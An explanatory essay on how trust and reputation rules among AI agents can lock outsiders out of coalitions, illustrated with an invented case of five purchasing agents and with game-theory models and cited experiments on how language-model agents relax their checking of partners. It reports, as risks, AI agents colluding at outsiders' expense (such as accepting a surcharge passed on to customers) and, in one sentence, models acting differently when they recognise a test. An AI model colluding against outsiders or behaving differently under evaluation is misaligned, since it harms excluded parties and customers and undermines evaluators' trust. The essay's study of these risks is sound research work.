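# When Trust Among AI Agents Entrenches Coalitions That Harm Outsiders

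## What is the risk, and how does the loop work?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, people or both in which each member chooses its own actions and has to deal with the others. Members can rarely check everything a partner does, so they rely on trust, which is an estimate of how likely the partner is to do its part, based on past dealings or reports. Trust makes cooperation easier, but it also favours members who have already earned some, and that advantage can reinforce itself. The risk is that agents who reward reliable partners with more trust end up forming a closed group that benefits its members and harms outsiders.

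Suppose five companies each leave their purchasing to an AI agent. The agents share a record of which suppliers delivered on time and to specification, and each places its next order with a supplier that has a good record. Then a new supplier enters the market, as cheap and reliable as the best one on the list. It has no record, so none of the agents orders from it, and so it never gets a record. Nobody chose to keep it out, and the companies have no reason to investigate because their own goods arrive on time.

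The example is invented, but the technology for it exists. *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on reputation among language models, describes ERC-8004, a standard from Ethereum blockchain developers that includes a registry for posting and looking up feedback on AI agents. Several other projects compute trust scores for agents, mostly from finished tasks, earlier dealings and past ratings.

An *agent* is any program or person that chooses actions and deals with others. A *language-model agent* is an agent driven by a large language model. The five buyers' shared rule, to pool their records and order from proven suppliers, is a *protocol*. A protocol may also settle what information to share or how to split gains. Agents that follow a protocol with one another and treat non-members differently form a *coalition*. Here the coalition includes the five buyers and the suppliers they keep going back to.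 An *outsider* is anyone who is affected by the coalition's conduct but has no part in it, such as the new supplier and the people who buy the five companies' products.

### The loop in four steps

1. A dealing succeeds. A buyer orders parts and they arrive on time.
2. Trust rises. The buyer thinks better of that supplier and, through the common record, so do the other four.
3. More dealings and less checking follow. The supplier gets more orders, and the buyers stop inspecting every delivery.
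4. The protocol spreads or hardens. Other buyers copy a rule that visibly works, or somebody writes it into the software as a default.

More orders bring more successful deliveries, and the loop closes.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models how trust replaces checking in a repeated game. Each time a player checks what a partner did, the player's payoff drops slightly. A player who always reciprocates takes this loss every round. A trusting player also checks every round at first, and keeps a tally of the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections. Once the tally reaches a threshold, the player simply cooperates, checking only with probability *p*. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to checking every round.

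If *p* is one in ten, the trusting player saves nine-tenths of the checking cost with an honest partner. But if the partner behaves well up to the threshold and then cheats, the player suffers about ten rounds of cheating (1/*p*) before a check reveals it, provided the relationship lasts that long. Han and colleagues found that trusting players can still outcompete constant reciprocators when the checking cost is large enough to matter, and that trusting players do best in long relationships with moderate stakes.

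That explains why checking declines, but not why dealings rise, because the model pairs agents at random and no agent can refuse a partner. There is more conjecture than measurement about how agents choose partners. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems may deal more with each other than with people, because other AI systems are available, fast, compatible or cheap, or simply because of bias. They call this "preferential attachment" and warn that it could distribute resources or power unequally. In their one real-world example, which was harmless, bots meant to enrich discussion on an online forum ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the humans.

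In the model of Han and colleagues, strategies spread because players tend to copy those who do better. Once every player follows the same strategy, there is nobody different to copy, and only a random experiment can move the population away from it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of hardening from file-sharing networks. Users may start by refusing to share with people who do not share, a habit each of them can drop. A developer can later build the same rule into the software, which then slows the service of anyone who contributes nothing.

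The loop can also reduce trust: when a delivery is late, trust falls, and so do orders. Hammond and colleagues define a feedback loop as a process that returns a system's output to it as input, which may amplify or dampen what the system does. Trust and orders therefore keep growing only for partners who keep delivering. This makes the loop awkward to object to, because the insiders really are good partners, but it leaves out others whom nobody has tried.

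### Why anyone cooperates at all

The standard model here is the donation game. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* tells it as a story about blood. Two people each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood costs the donor *c* and brings the recipient a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. Each of them decides whether to give, and the payoffs to the one choosing are these:

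| | Partner gives | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **Withhold** | *b* | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gets exactly *c* more by withholding than by giving. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have gotten *b* − *c* if both had given. When two players meet only once, mutual withholding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

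Repetition changes this. If each round is followed by another with probability *w*, the average relationship lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. Suppose the partner gives until the other player first withholds, then never gives again. Giving every time earns (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total on average, while withholding earns *b* once and nothing afterwards. Giving is therefore at least as good whenever *w* ≥ *c*/*b*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough, and at *w* = 0.9 giving earns 20 on average while withholding earns 3. This is a simple case of the folk theorem, by which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in repeated play. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* invokes the theorem for the same game.

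Mutual cooperation is never the only stable state. A player who gives to a partner who never gives loses *c* and gets nothing back, so two players who have always refused each other have no reason to stop. A buyer and its regular supplier can therefore cooperate for years while the same buyer and the newcomer keep refusing each other.

Repeated interaction between the same two parties can sustain only so much cooperation. In a large population, as *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out, agents cannot remember every partner, and they may misread what a partner did. Reputation makes up for these limits by letting agents help those who are known to have helped others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. In the version that *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes, other members watch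 whether a donor gives and adjust the donor's standing. A good standing later attracts help from third parties, so the two original players need never meet again. Dafoe and colleagues compare a reputation to collateral, something valuable that its owner would forfeit by cheating.

Suppose a supplier will meet each of the five buyers exactly once. If the buyers keep their experiences to themselves, it can skimp on every order and lose nothing. If they share records, skimping on the first order saves 1 but forfeits four later deals worth 2 each. Sharing records therefore makes it safe to deal with a supplier they have never met, as long as it has a record. But it also gives buyers a reason to pass over a newcomer that has none, and the payoffs can disfavor the newcomer even when every buyer is fair-minded.

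### Exclusion, exploitation and lock-in

Three outcomes often go under one name, and the purchasing agents show why it pays to keep them apart.

*Exclusion* means that coalition members don't deal with outsiders, such as the new supplier. Whether exclusion also harms the supplier depends on what would have happened without the coalition's conduct. If the five buyers would otherwise have spread their orders over every competent firm, the supplier has lost business because of the shared record. But without the record, the buyers might have trusted only firms they had used for decades, in which case the supplier has lost nothing. Exclusion may also matter little to a supplier with five hundred other potential customers.

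*Exploitation* means that outsiders lose because of what the members do. Suppose the favoured suppliers add a surcharge, all five buyers accept it, and all five companies pass it on to their customers, much as sellers do when they fix prices. The customers still deal with the coalition, but they pay more.

*Lock-in* occurs when a state persists after its original cause has gone, because no single agent gains by leaving it. Perhaps vetting a new supplier took three weeks when the record began and takes an hour now. The list may still survive, because the first buyer to try a newcomer bears the whole risk of a bad delivery, while its present suppliers already serve it well. Lock-in can be harmless. For example, everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road, and nobody gains by switching alone. Lock-in becomes a worry when the state that persists involves exclusion or exploitation.

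A rule of this sort can work well within one group and fail where two groups meet. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which in their set-up have cars pull to the left. They then put the two on the same road. The specialised pair failed to clear a path for the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. Because the researchers built in the clash, the result shows that incompatible conventions can cause failures but gives no evidence that trust would produce such conventions.

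### Where the concern comes from

Dafoe and colleagues argue for more research on cooperation, but a late section of their paper covers what could go wrong with it. They observe that better cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, but doesn't necessarily help people outside what they call the "cooperating set". Most of their examples involve humans. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals do business with strangers. Bidders at an auction collude on prices that suit them. Lobbies join forces to move wealth to themselves without producing any, which economists call rent seeking.

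The difficulty is that the good and bad cases rely on the same skills. An agent that understands its partner's situation can find a bargain that suits both, but it can also find the partner's weak spot. Learning to sound honest helps both truthful agents and liars. An agent that can commit itself to an action can make both promises and threats believable. Hammond and colleagues call commitment and reputation "dual-use" for this reason, noting that ransomware works better if the victim believes that paying will bring the files back. The five buyers' record would help enforce deliveries just as well if the goods were stolen card numbers instead of office chairs.

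Dafoe and colleagues start from the view that large, broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to do good overall. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while the harm to those left out is a side effect, which they expect will often be smaller. Gains in the power to coerce tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons. They also argue that, over the long run of evolution and history, large inclusive structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) goes further and lists a lower chance of lock-in among the benefits of cooperation, since groups that can act together can also replace a bad system they all depend on.

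This argument is serious and probably right for many kinds of cooperation. Five buyers who can coordinate could agree to give every newcomer a trial order. But the baseline concerns skill that spreads widely, and a loop that gives more dealings to those who already have them can keep the gains narrow. Dafoe and colleagues also argue in cooperation's favour that it reinforces itself, because agents benefit from helping others become better cooperators. That applies to others they expect to deal with, but the five buyers have little to gain from coaching a supplier they never use.

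Hammond and colleagues supply the vocabulary that much of the later discussion uses. They sort failures by whether cooperation among the agents is desirable and by how far the agents' aims agree:

- *Miscoordination*: the agents want the same thing and still fail to bring it about, as with the two driving models.
- *Conflict*: their aims differ in part, and they end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
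- *Collusion*: they cooperate where they should not, usually in secret and at the expense of somebody else.

The purchasing agents fit none of these headings well. They coordinate smoothly, have no quarrel with anyone, and hide nothing. Collusion comes closest, and a surcharge passed on to customers would count as collusion. But an outsider can go without orders for years while no insider does anything that a court or an engineer would call colluding. The survey's chapter on trust deals mainly with too little trust, or with commitments that somebody abuses. It gives less space to trust that works as intended and keeps benefiting the same few insiders.

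### A hypothesis with several links

The full loop remains a hypothesis, and it requires all four steps to hold. If each step followed in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all four would follow in about two cases out of five. Each step therefore needs its own test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the survey in February 2025, stated that most of the dynamics in the survey had not yet emerged.

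One link in the loop runs from success to trust. *MiniRep* raises the problem that a language-model agent's reliability depends heavily on the task, so a good record on one kind of task may be a poor guide to another. Agents may also change their behaviour or coordinate their answers. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) puts language-model agents through repeated negotiations and has them assess their counterparts after each game. One method turns the agents' feedback into a trust score by a fixed statistical rule, another has the model grade each counterpart on five set measures of behaviour, and a third lets the model choose the criteria. The experiment tests whether such scores can identify a hidden adversary. It separately examines how explicit trust affects an agent's reasoning when it proposes or votes on a deal, which matters because an agent might judge its partners well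 and then choose among them on other grounds.

Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that testing current models on the Prisoner's Dilemma again would prove little. The models have probably seen the game in their training data, rewording it can change their choices, and some behave differently when they recognise a test. They are also not very strategic yet, so an agent that cooperates may be failing to pursue its goal. Tilli proposes measuring particular properties of agents across many different tasks, such as how well an agent judges the trustworthiness of others, how it reasons about which coalitions to join, and whether it cooperates better with some partners than with others for reasons unrelated to cooperation. To test the purchasing agents for that last property, researchers could offer each buyer two suppliers with the same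 price and record, only one of them from its own circle, and count the orders each supplier receives.

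## How can trust alone shut out an equally good newcomer?

An agent that learns only from its own dealings gets no information about partners it never picks. If it starts out trusting a newcomer less than its regular partners, and always picks whoever it trusts most, it will never collect the evidence that could change its mind. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile to newcomers and no rule excludes them.

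### The arithmetic of never trying

Suppose an agent keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each partner, which is its estimate of how likely that partner is to succeed. After each dealing it moves the number part of the way towards what happened:

new trust = old trust + α × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The learning rate α sets how much one outcome shifts the estimate. With α = 0.1, a success raises trust from 0.5 to 0.55, and a failure lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45. The agent updates only its trust in the partner it has just dealt with.

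One of the five purchasing agents has a regular supplier that delivers properly 80% of the time, and the agent's trust in it is 0.8, which is exactly right. A newcomer also delivers properly 80% of the time, but the agent has never used it and starts its trust at 0.5. The agent orders from whichever supplier it trusts more. Its trust in the regular supplier hovers around 0.8, so that supplier gets the orders. Its trust in the newcomer stays at 0.5 because the newcomer gets no orders.

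The newcomer could get in only if the regular supplier had a bad run. The quickest way for trust in the regular supplier to fall from 0.8 to below 0.5 is five failures in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 3,000. Even then, the two suppliers would most likely just swap places. Trust in the newcomer would climb towards 0.8, trust in the old supplier would stay at about 0.47, and the buyer would still be ignoring a good supplier.

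The buyer can't see this from its own results. Four out of five orders arrive properly, and the same would be true if it bought from the newcomer. If the newcomer succeeded 95% of the time, the buyer's habit would lead to more failed orders, and the buyer still wouldn't find out.

The buyer could instead explore, by occasionally dealing with a partner that does not look best. Suppose it orders from the newcomer in one round out of twenty, regardless of trust. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.8 on average, so after *n* trials the newcomer's expected trust is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ. That gives 0.62 after five trials and 0.70 after ten, and it passes 0.75 at the eighteenth. A single failure by the regular supplier can then send the next order to the newcomer, because it lowers the supplier's trust from 0.8 to 0.72. But eighteen trials at one in twenty take about 360 rounds, which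 is almost seven years for a buyer that orders once a week.

Five buyers who pool their results need only about 72 rounds, because each buyer's trials update the number that all five use.

This depends on the exploration continuing, and some designs reduce it as trust settles. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes game-playing agents whose exploration rate shrinks by half a percent per step while their trust is stable, down to a set minimum. Those agents explore actions, not partners, and keep no record of individual partners, so they can't shut anyone out in this way. But if a buyer tried suppliers on the same schedule, starting at 5% and with no minimum, the newcomer could expect only about ten trials in total, and the buyer's trust in it would stall near 0.7.

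### Bad luck that nobody corrects

A supplier can be shut out even without a low starting number. If the buyer starts both suppliers at 0.8, it orders from one until a failure lowers that supplier's number to, say, 0.72, and then switches to the other. It switches back only when the second supplier's number falls below 0.72, and that number then freezes at its lower value. Each switch leaves the abandoned supplier at a new low, so switches become rarer. Eventually the buyer spends very long stretches with one supplier, while the other, which is no worse, gets no orders until its rival has an unusually bad run of failures.

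Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. An agent that overrates a partner keeps dealing with it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underrates a partner stops dealing with it and so doesn't discover the mistake. Denrell and March showed that any process that repeats successful choices is therefore biased against alternatives that look worse at first than they are, in particular risky and novel ones. Newcomers are novel, so the bias applies to them. Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when agents learn more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory, because such agents keep trying partners that better learners would have dropped. However, they also stay longer with bad partners.

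An agent can underrate a partner without cutting it off completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) imagines a learner who tries an option twice. If the two results average above the option's true mean, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The learner then averages all the results, giving each equal weight, yet 58.7% of these averages fall below the true mean. The first two results make up two-thirds of the final average after an unlucky start, but only one-sixth after a lucky one, because ten more results dilute them.

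Denrell proves that the same bias affects the update rule given above, even when the starting estimate is exactly right. A Bayesian learner, who adjusts for how much evidence supports each estimate, has no bias on average. But in the standard case, where both the results and the learner's initial expectations follow bell curves, more than half of such learners still end up underrating the option, while a minority overrate it by enough to balance them. For learners who take plain averages, the bias fades as results accumulate, so it is mainly a problem for partners with short records.

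Denrell's earlier *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies this to social life. People keep meeting their neighbours and colleagues whether or not they like them, so they can revise a bad first impression. If a stranger makes a bad impression, they can avoid that person, and the impression lasts. The paper offers this as one explanation of why people tend to think worse of members of other groups. The explanation requires only that people meet members of their own group more often.

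Pooling, which helped the newcomer earlier, can also shut it out. Suppose the five buyers refuse to deal with anyone whose trust is below 0.5, and a newcomer's first delivery has a 1 in 5 chance of going wrong. If the buyers share one record, that failure puts the newcomer's trust at 0.45 with all of them, and it never gets a second order. If each buyer keeps its own record, the newcomer loses all five at the first attempt only if it fails each buyer's first order, which has a 1 in 3,125 chance of happening.

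Denrell and Le Mens (2016) study how this happens in groups in *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions*. In their model, people are more likely to sample popular options than unpopular ones. If most of the group happens to turn against an option, hardly anyone samples it again, so the shared opinion persists whether or not it is right. The five buyers' agreement about a supplier is therefore weak evidence, because it may rest on a single delivery.

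Learning from others doesn't always go this way. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) combined computer models with a large online study and found that people made better decisions when they could learn from others, even though most were individually too wary of risk. Much probably depends on whether somebody in the group keeps trying the unpopular option, and among five buyers with a common cut-off, nobody does.

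### When every dealing succeeds

In these examples, a low starting estimate or an unlucky failure shut the newcomer out. But business can also drift towards one partner when no dealing fails. The standard model is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball for partner A and one for partner B. An agent draws a ball at random, deals with that partner, then puts the ball back with another for the same partner. A partner's chance of being drawn is its share of the balls, so each dealing makes the next one with the same partner a little more likely.

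After three draws, the chance that A was chosen every time is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four. The chance of two As and a B in a particular order is one in twelve, and there are three possible orders, so the total is also one in four. By symmetry, A is equally likely to have been chosen zero, one, two or three times. The same holds for any number of draws, so A's long-run share of the business is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. That share has a 20% chance of being above 80% and a 20% chance of being below 20%, so there is a 40% chance that one of two equally good partners ends up with more than four-fifths of the business, whereas each would have got half if the agent had tossed a fair coin each time.

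A head start matters even more. If A already has ten balls when B arrives with one, B's expected share stays at one in eleven, and the chance that its share settles above half is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

Still, B keeps getting some orders in the ordinary urn, though perhaps only a few. That changes if reinforcement is stronger than proportional. Suppose each partner starts with one ball, and the agent chooses between them with probability proportional to the *square* of their number of balls. After nine straight dealings with A, B's chance of the next one is 1 in 101, compared with 1 in 11 in the ordinary urn. The agent now has a 54% chance of dealing only with whichever partner it chooses first. Otherwise, it tries both for a while and then settles on one permanently.

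Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2000), built networks out of such urns. Every morning each of ten agents visits one of the others, and every visit is equally pleasant, whoever the host is. In a typical run, the agents' habits settled into a lopsided pattern within a few hundred rounds, with one agent going to the same host more than half the time. Another run from the same starting point gave a different pattern.

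Skyrms and Pemantle then made memories fade by multiplying all the old weights by 0.9 after each round. Each agent ended up visiting a single host forever, though all nine candidates were equally good. When a visit also made the host more likely to return it, the group mostly broke up into closed pairs. Fading memory has this effect because a short run of visits to one host is enough to outweigh everything older. The update rule for trust also has a fading memory, but it leaves the scores of neglected partners unchanged, while Skyrms and Pemantle let them decay.

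These results describe the very long run, which can take an enormous number of rounds to reach. In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms have each agent pick two others in every round to form a trio, and again every trio is equally rewarding. They simulated a population of six 1,000 times at each of several rates of forgetting. When old weights lost 50% of their value each round, all 1,000 populations split into two closed trios. At 40%, 994 did; at 30%, 13 did; and at 20%, none did within a million rounds. Yet they also proved that, at any rate of forgetting, a population of six or more will eventually split into closed cliques of three to five members. The waiting time grows exponentially as memory lengthens, so the proof doesn't show whether cliques will form in a realistic time. To judge that for a real system, one would have to know how heavily its agents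 weigh recent dealings. The permanence also depends on agents never choosing at random. With a small fixed chance of a random visit, agents with full memories drift back to visiting others equally, and agents with fading memories can jump from one favourite to another.

Being choosy about partners can help agents cooperate. Skyrms and Pemantle also let their agents play a stag hunt, a game in which two players who both hunt stag get 1 each, a player who hunts rabbit gets 0.75 regardless, and a player who hunts stag with a rabbit hunter gets nothing. Hunters who learned whom to visit soon found others of their own kind, which made hunting stag safe. When each hunter had only a 1% chance per round of switching to whatever had just worked best, 71% of runs ended with everybody hunting stag. At 10%, the hunters switched before they had found good partners, and only 22% of runs ended that way.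 The stag hunters had good reason to avoid rabbit hunters, who would have left them with nothing. But the same learning produces the same closed circles among agents who don't differ at all.

### Less checking for old partners

Trust also affects how closely an agent monitors its partner. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. An observer can then measure trust by counting how often an agent gives up some payoff to check its partner. This is convenient for language models because it doesn't require knowing their inner workings, which are hard to read.

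Perret and colleagues add honest mistakes to an earlier model by Han and colleagues, in which a player checks its partner's moves every round until the partner has earned enough credit, and only occasionally after that. A player who checks every round and answers each failure to cooperate with one of its own can ruin a good relationship over a single mistake. A trusting player misses most mistakes because it rarely checks, so cooperation continues. In the extended model, trust still helped cooperation when players erred in up to 10% of their moves.

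But only partners who have already earned trust get this leniency. Suppose the buyer inspects a quarter of the regular supplier's deliveries and all of the newcomer's, and counts every uninspected delivery as a success. If both suppliers fail 20% of the time, the buyer will record failures in 5% of the regular supplier's deliveries and 20% of the newcomer's. Its trust will settle around 0.95 for the regular supplier and 0.8 for the newcomer. More trial orders can't close this gap, because it comes from how the buyer gathers evidence. A buyer who updated its trust only after an inspection would avoid the problem.

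*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses checking to measure trust among language-model agents. Four agents must give a four-part password to escape a room, and each knows only one part. For the other parts, an agent can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, it can pass, pay one of its four coins to solve another part itself, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

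Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory between games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which the scripted agent was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
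|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%, while the two smaller ones changed much less. A single failure in the first game had a lasting effect on some models. After such a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking through ten faultless games about as much as if it had no memory of them. Chen presents this lasting effect as a general pattern among the capable models, but Sonnet checked just as little after an early failure as after none.

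The timing of failures mattered too. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner, compared with 24% when the two failures came four games apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. So a newcomer with two bad deliveries in a row could look worse than one whose two were spread out.

The models that trusted quickly also tended to score well. GPT-5.1 had the best score in all six scenarios, and with a reliable partner its agents kept an average of 3.8 of their 4 coins. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last every time. It spent its coins on checks and seldom volunteered, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody had volunteered. Much of this is due to the game's design. Trust was usually the right choice because the puzzles were simple arithmetic, the scripted partner was wrong in at most three games out of eleven, and the rules penalized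 delay. Trust worked less well when the partner failed in the first two games, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 3.8 to 1.9. Chen ran each condition only five or ten times per model, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

The experiment has no outsiders, since the same four agents play every game and cannot choose or refuse partners. A partner that failed early stayed in the game, so the models kept collecting evidence about it and many eventually relaxed their checking again, a chance the new supplier never gets. The results do suggest a motive for leaving the supplier out, though. Opus made 4.9 checks per game when it had no history with its partner and 1.3 when the partner had a clean record. If those agents could choose whom to work with, a newcomer exactly as reliable as the old partner would at first need more checking.

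## Why do reputation rules favour insiders when nobody intends harm?

A single buyer can overlook a good supplier out of habit. In a population, agents also rely on one another's reports, which usually spread more easily within a group than between groups. Several mathematical models show how agents can then end up helping insiders and refusing equally deserving outsiders, even when none of them has anything against outsiders.

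### How often agents know a partner's record

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a simple condition for indirect reciprocity. In the donation game, where helping costs the donor *c* and brings the recipient *b*, cooperation can hold when

*q* > *c*/*b*

where *q* is the chance that an agent knows its partner's record.

The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* show when helpers do better than a lone cheat. Suppose helpers help everyone except partners they know to be cheats. Being helped adds *b* to an agent's payoff, and helping subtracts *c*, so two agents who help each other get *b* − *c* each. A cheat never helps, so it never loses *c*, but it gets *b* only from helpers who don't know its record. If a helper knows that record with probability *q*, the cheat gets (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helpers therefore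 do better when *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

If help gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the helper, cooperation lasts only when agents know more than a third of their partners' records. Suppose the members of two groups know 90% of the records inside their own group and 20% of those in the other. A helper earns 2 in either group, but a cheat earns 0.3 with insiders and 2.4 with outsiders. Insiders therefore keep helping one another, while cooperation between the groups collapses and outsiders get nothing.

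The groups could fix this by sharing enough records to raise *q* above a third. A larger benefit would also work. With a benefit of 6 and the same 20% of records, a helper earns 5 and a cheat 4.8, so agents may cooperate with outsiders on valuable dealings while refusing them small favours.

This example treats dealings within groups and dealings between groups as separate games. In practice, an agent that turns away an outsider may lose standing within its own group, depending on how the group judges such refusals.

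### Judging outsiders by their group

The simplest way to judge a donor is by whether it helped. Under other rules, its reputation also depends on whether the recipient deserved help. The table shows the reputation a donor receives under four common rules.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
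| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, applies these rules to a population divided into many large groups. Agents know the personal reputations of their own group's members, but they judge all the members of another group by a single reputation for the whole group. Psychologists have found that people do something similar, seeing outsiders as more alike than they really are. Each round of the model goes as follows:

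1. A random donor meets a random recipient, who belongs to the donor's own group with probability *r*.
2. The donor looks up the recipient's personal reputation if they share a group, and otherwise the reputation of the recipient's group. It then helps or refuses.
3. Observers in the donor's group update the donor's personal reputation. If the recipient was an outsider, observers elsewhere also update the reputation of the donor's whole group.
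4. Now and then an observer makes a mistake and records the opposite of what it intended.

Observers may use separate rules for judging how insiders treat each other, how insiders treat outsiders, and how other groups behave. Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of judging rules and ways of acting, looking for those in which neither a lone deviant nor a group of deviants would do better. Not counting mirror-image duplicates, 270 stable combinations produced full cooperation inside groups. Agents always helped outsiders in 18 of these, helped them half the time in 12, and never helped them in the other 240. These counts don't show that favouritism is more likely, because the model doesn't describe how a population arrives at its rules.

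Total refusal to help outsiders lasts because the donor's own group doesn't penalise it. A member who helped an outsider would lose *c* and gain nothing within its own group, and one member's help can't change the reputation of a large group. The outsider can't earn help through its own conduct either, because nobody looks at its personal record.

The half-and-half cases come from how outside observers judge refusals. Under image scoring or shunning, a group loses standing when its member refuses a badly regarded group, even if that group deserved to be refused. A bad reputation therefore spreads from group to group as easily as a good one. Occasional mistakes in both directions then leave each group in good standing half the time.

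Favouritism also leaves insiders worse off. When helping gives the recipient 3 points and takes 1 from the helper, and 80% of meetings are inside the group, agents earn an average of 2 points per round if everyone helps everyone, 1.8 if they help outsiders half the time, and 1.6 if they never do. They would all gain if everyone helped outsiders, but no single agent gains by starting first, so the arrangement meets the definition of lock-in.

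Nearly all of these combinations share the condition *br* > *c*, which is Nowak's condition with *r* in place of *q*. The substitution makes sense because an agent sees its partner's personal record only when they belong to the same group. Masuda concludes that group reputations don't let indirect reciprocity work in larger populations than it otherwise would.

Cooperation across groups can survive if insiders mark down a member who refuses to cooperate with a well-regarded outside group, and if outside observers excuse refusals to cooperate with badly regarded groups. The member's refusal doesn't hurt other insiders directly, but they have a reason to mark it down because it would damage their group's reputation. If observers use the same rule for all three kinds of judgment, full cooperation is the only productive outcome that remains stable, and the rule must be simple standing or stern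 judging. If agents were persuaded to be kinder to outsiders but the judging rules stayed the same, the kindness would not last, because no set of rules in the model supports both favouritism and full cooperation.

In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) tested whether people apply a double standard. They sorted 604 people in Japan into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then asked them to rate imaginary donors from both groups on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient below those who refused a bad one. When a donor had helped, the recipient's reputation affected the rating more if donor and recipient both belonged to the rater's own group than if both were outsiders. It still mattered when both were outsiders, which suggests that participants applied the same standard to them,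 but less strongly. Groups based on taste in paintings may be too trivial to bring out a stronger bias.

### When groups keep separate records

Groups that apply the same standard can still treat insiders and outsiders unequally if they keep separate records. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, Nakamura and Masuda (2012) study agents who ignore group membership. Everyone helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses the rest, and every observer judges insiders and outsiders by the same rule. The groups differ only in that each has its own observer, whose records only that group's members can see.

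Suppose Ada and Ben belong to the same group. Their group's observer has mistakenly marked Ben as bad, while a neighbouring group's observer has correctly marked him as good. Ada consults her group's record and refuses to help Ben. Her group's observer approves, but the neighbouring observer sees her refuse a good recipient and marks her as bad. The neighbours now refuse to help Ada, although she followed the rule everyone is supposed to follow.

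Under simple standing, such disagreements tend to disappear because helping always earns a good reputation. Ada can regain hers with the neighbours by helping anyone. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient is bad, so the neighbours will approve of Ada only if they and her group agree about the recipient. Disagreement about a recipient therefore spreads to the donor, and after enough mistakes, the two groups' records of Ada agree only half the time.

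If 80% of meetings are within groups and observers make mistakes 1% of the time, agents that follow simple standing help insiders 99% of the time and outsiders about 98% of the time. Agents that follow stern judging also help insiders 99% of the time, but they help outsiders only 50% of the time. No agent in this population cheats, so every refusal stems from an error in somebody's record.

Stern judging produced full cooperation when groups shared their opinions of each other, as in Masuda's earlier model. It fails here because the groups can't share those opinions. Companies that want their purchasing agents to treat newcomers fairly would therefore need to check whether the agents use the same records as well as the same rule.

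With many groups, stern judging is stable when *b*/*c* exceeds 1/θ, where *b* is the benefit of helping, *c* is its cost and θ is the share of meetings inside groups. Simple standing, which is more lenient, is stable only when *b*/*c* is below 1/(1 − θ). If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, simple standing is stable only if more than two-thirds of meetings are inside groups. Otherwise, agents who help everybody do better and spread, because they avoid the occasional undeserved bad mark.

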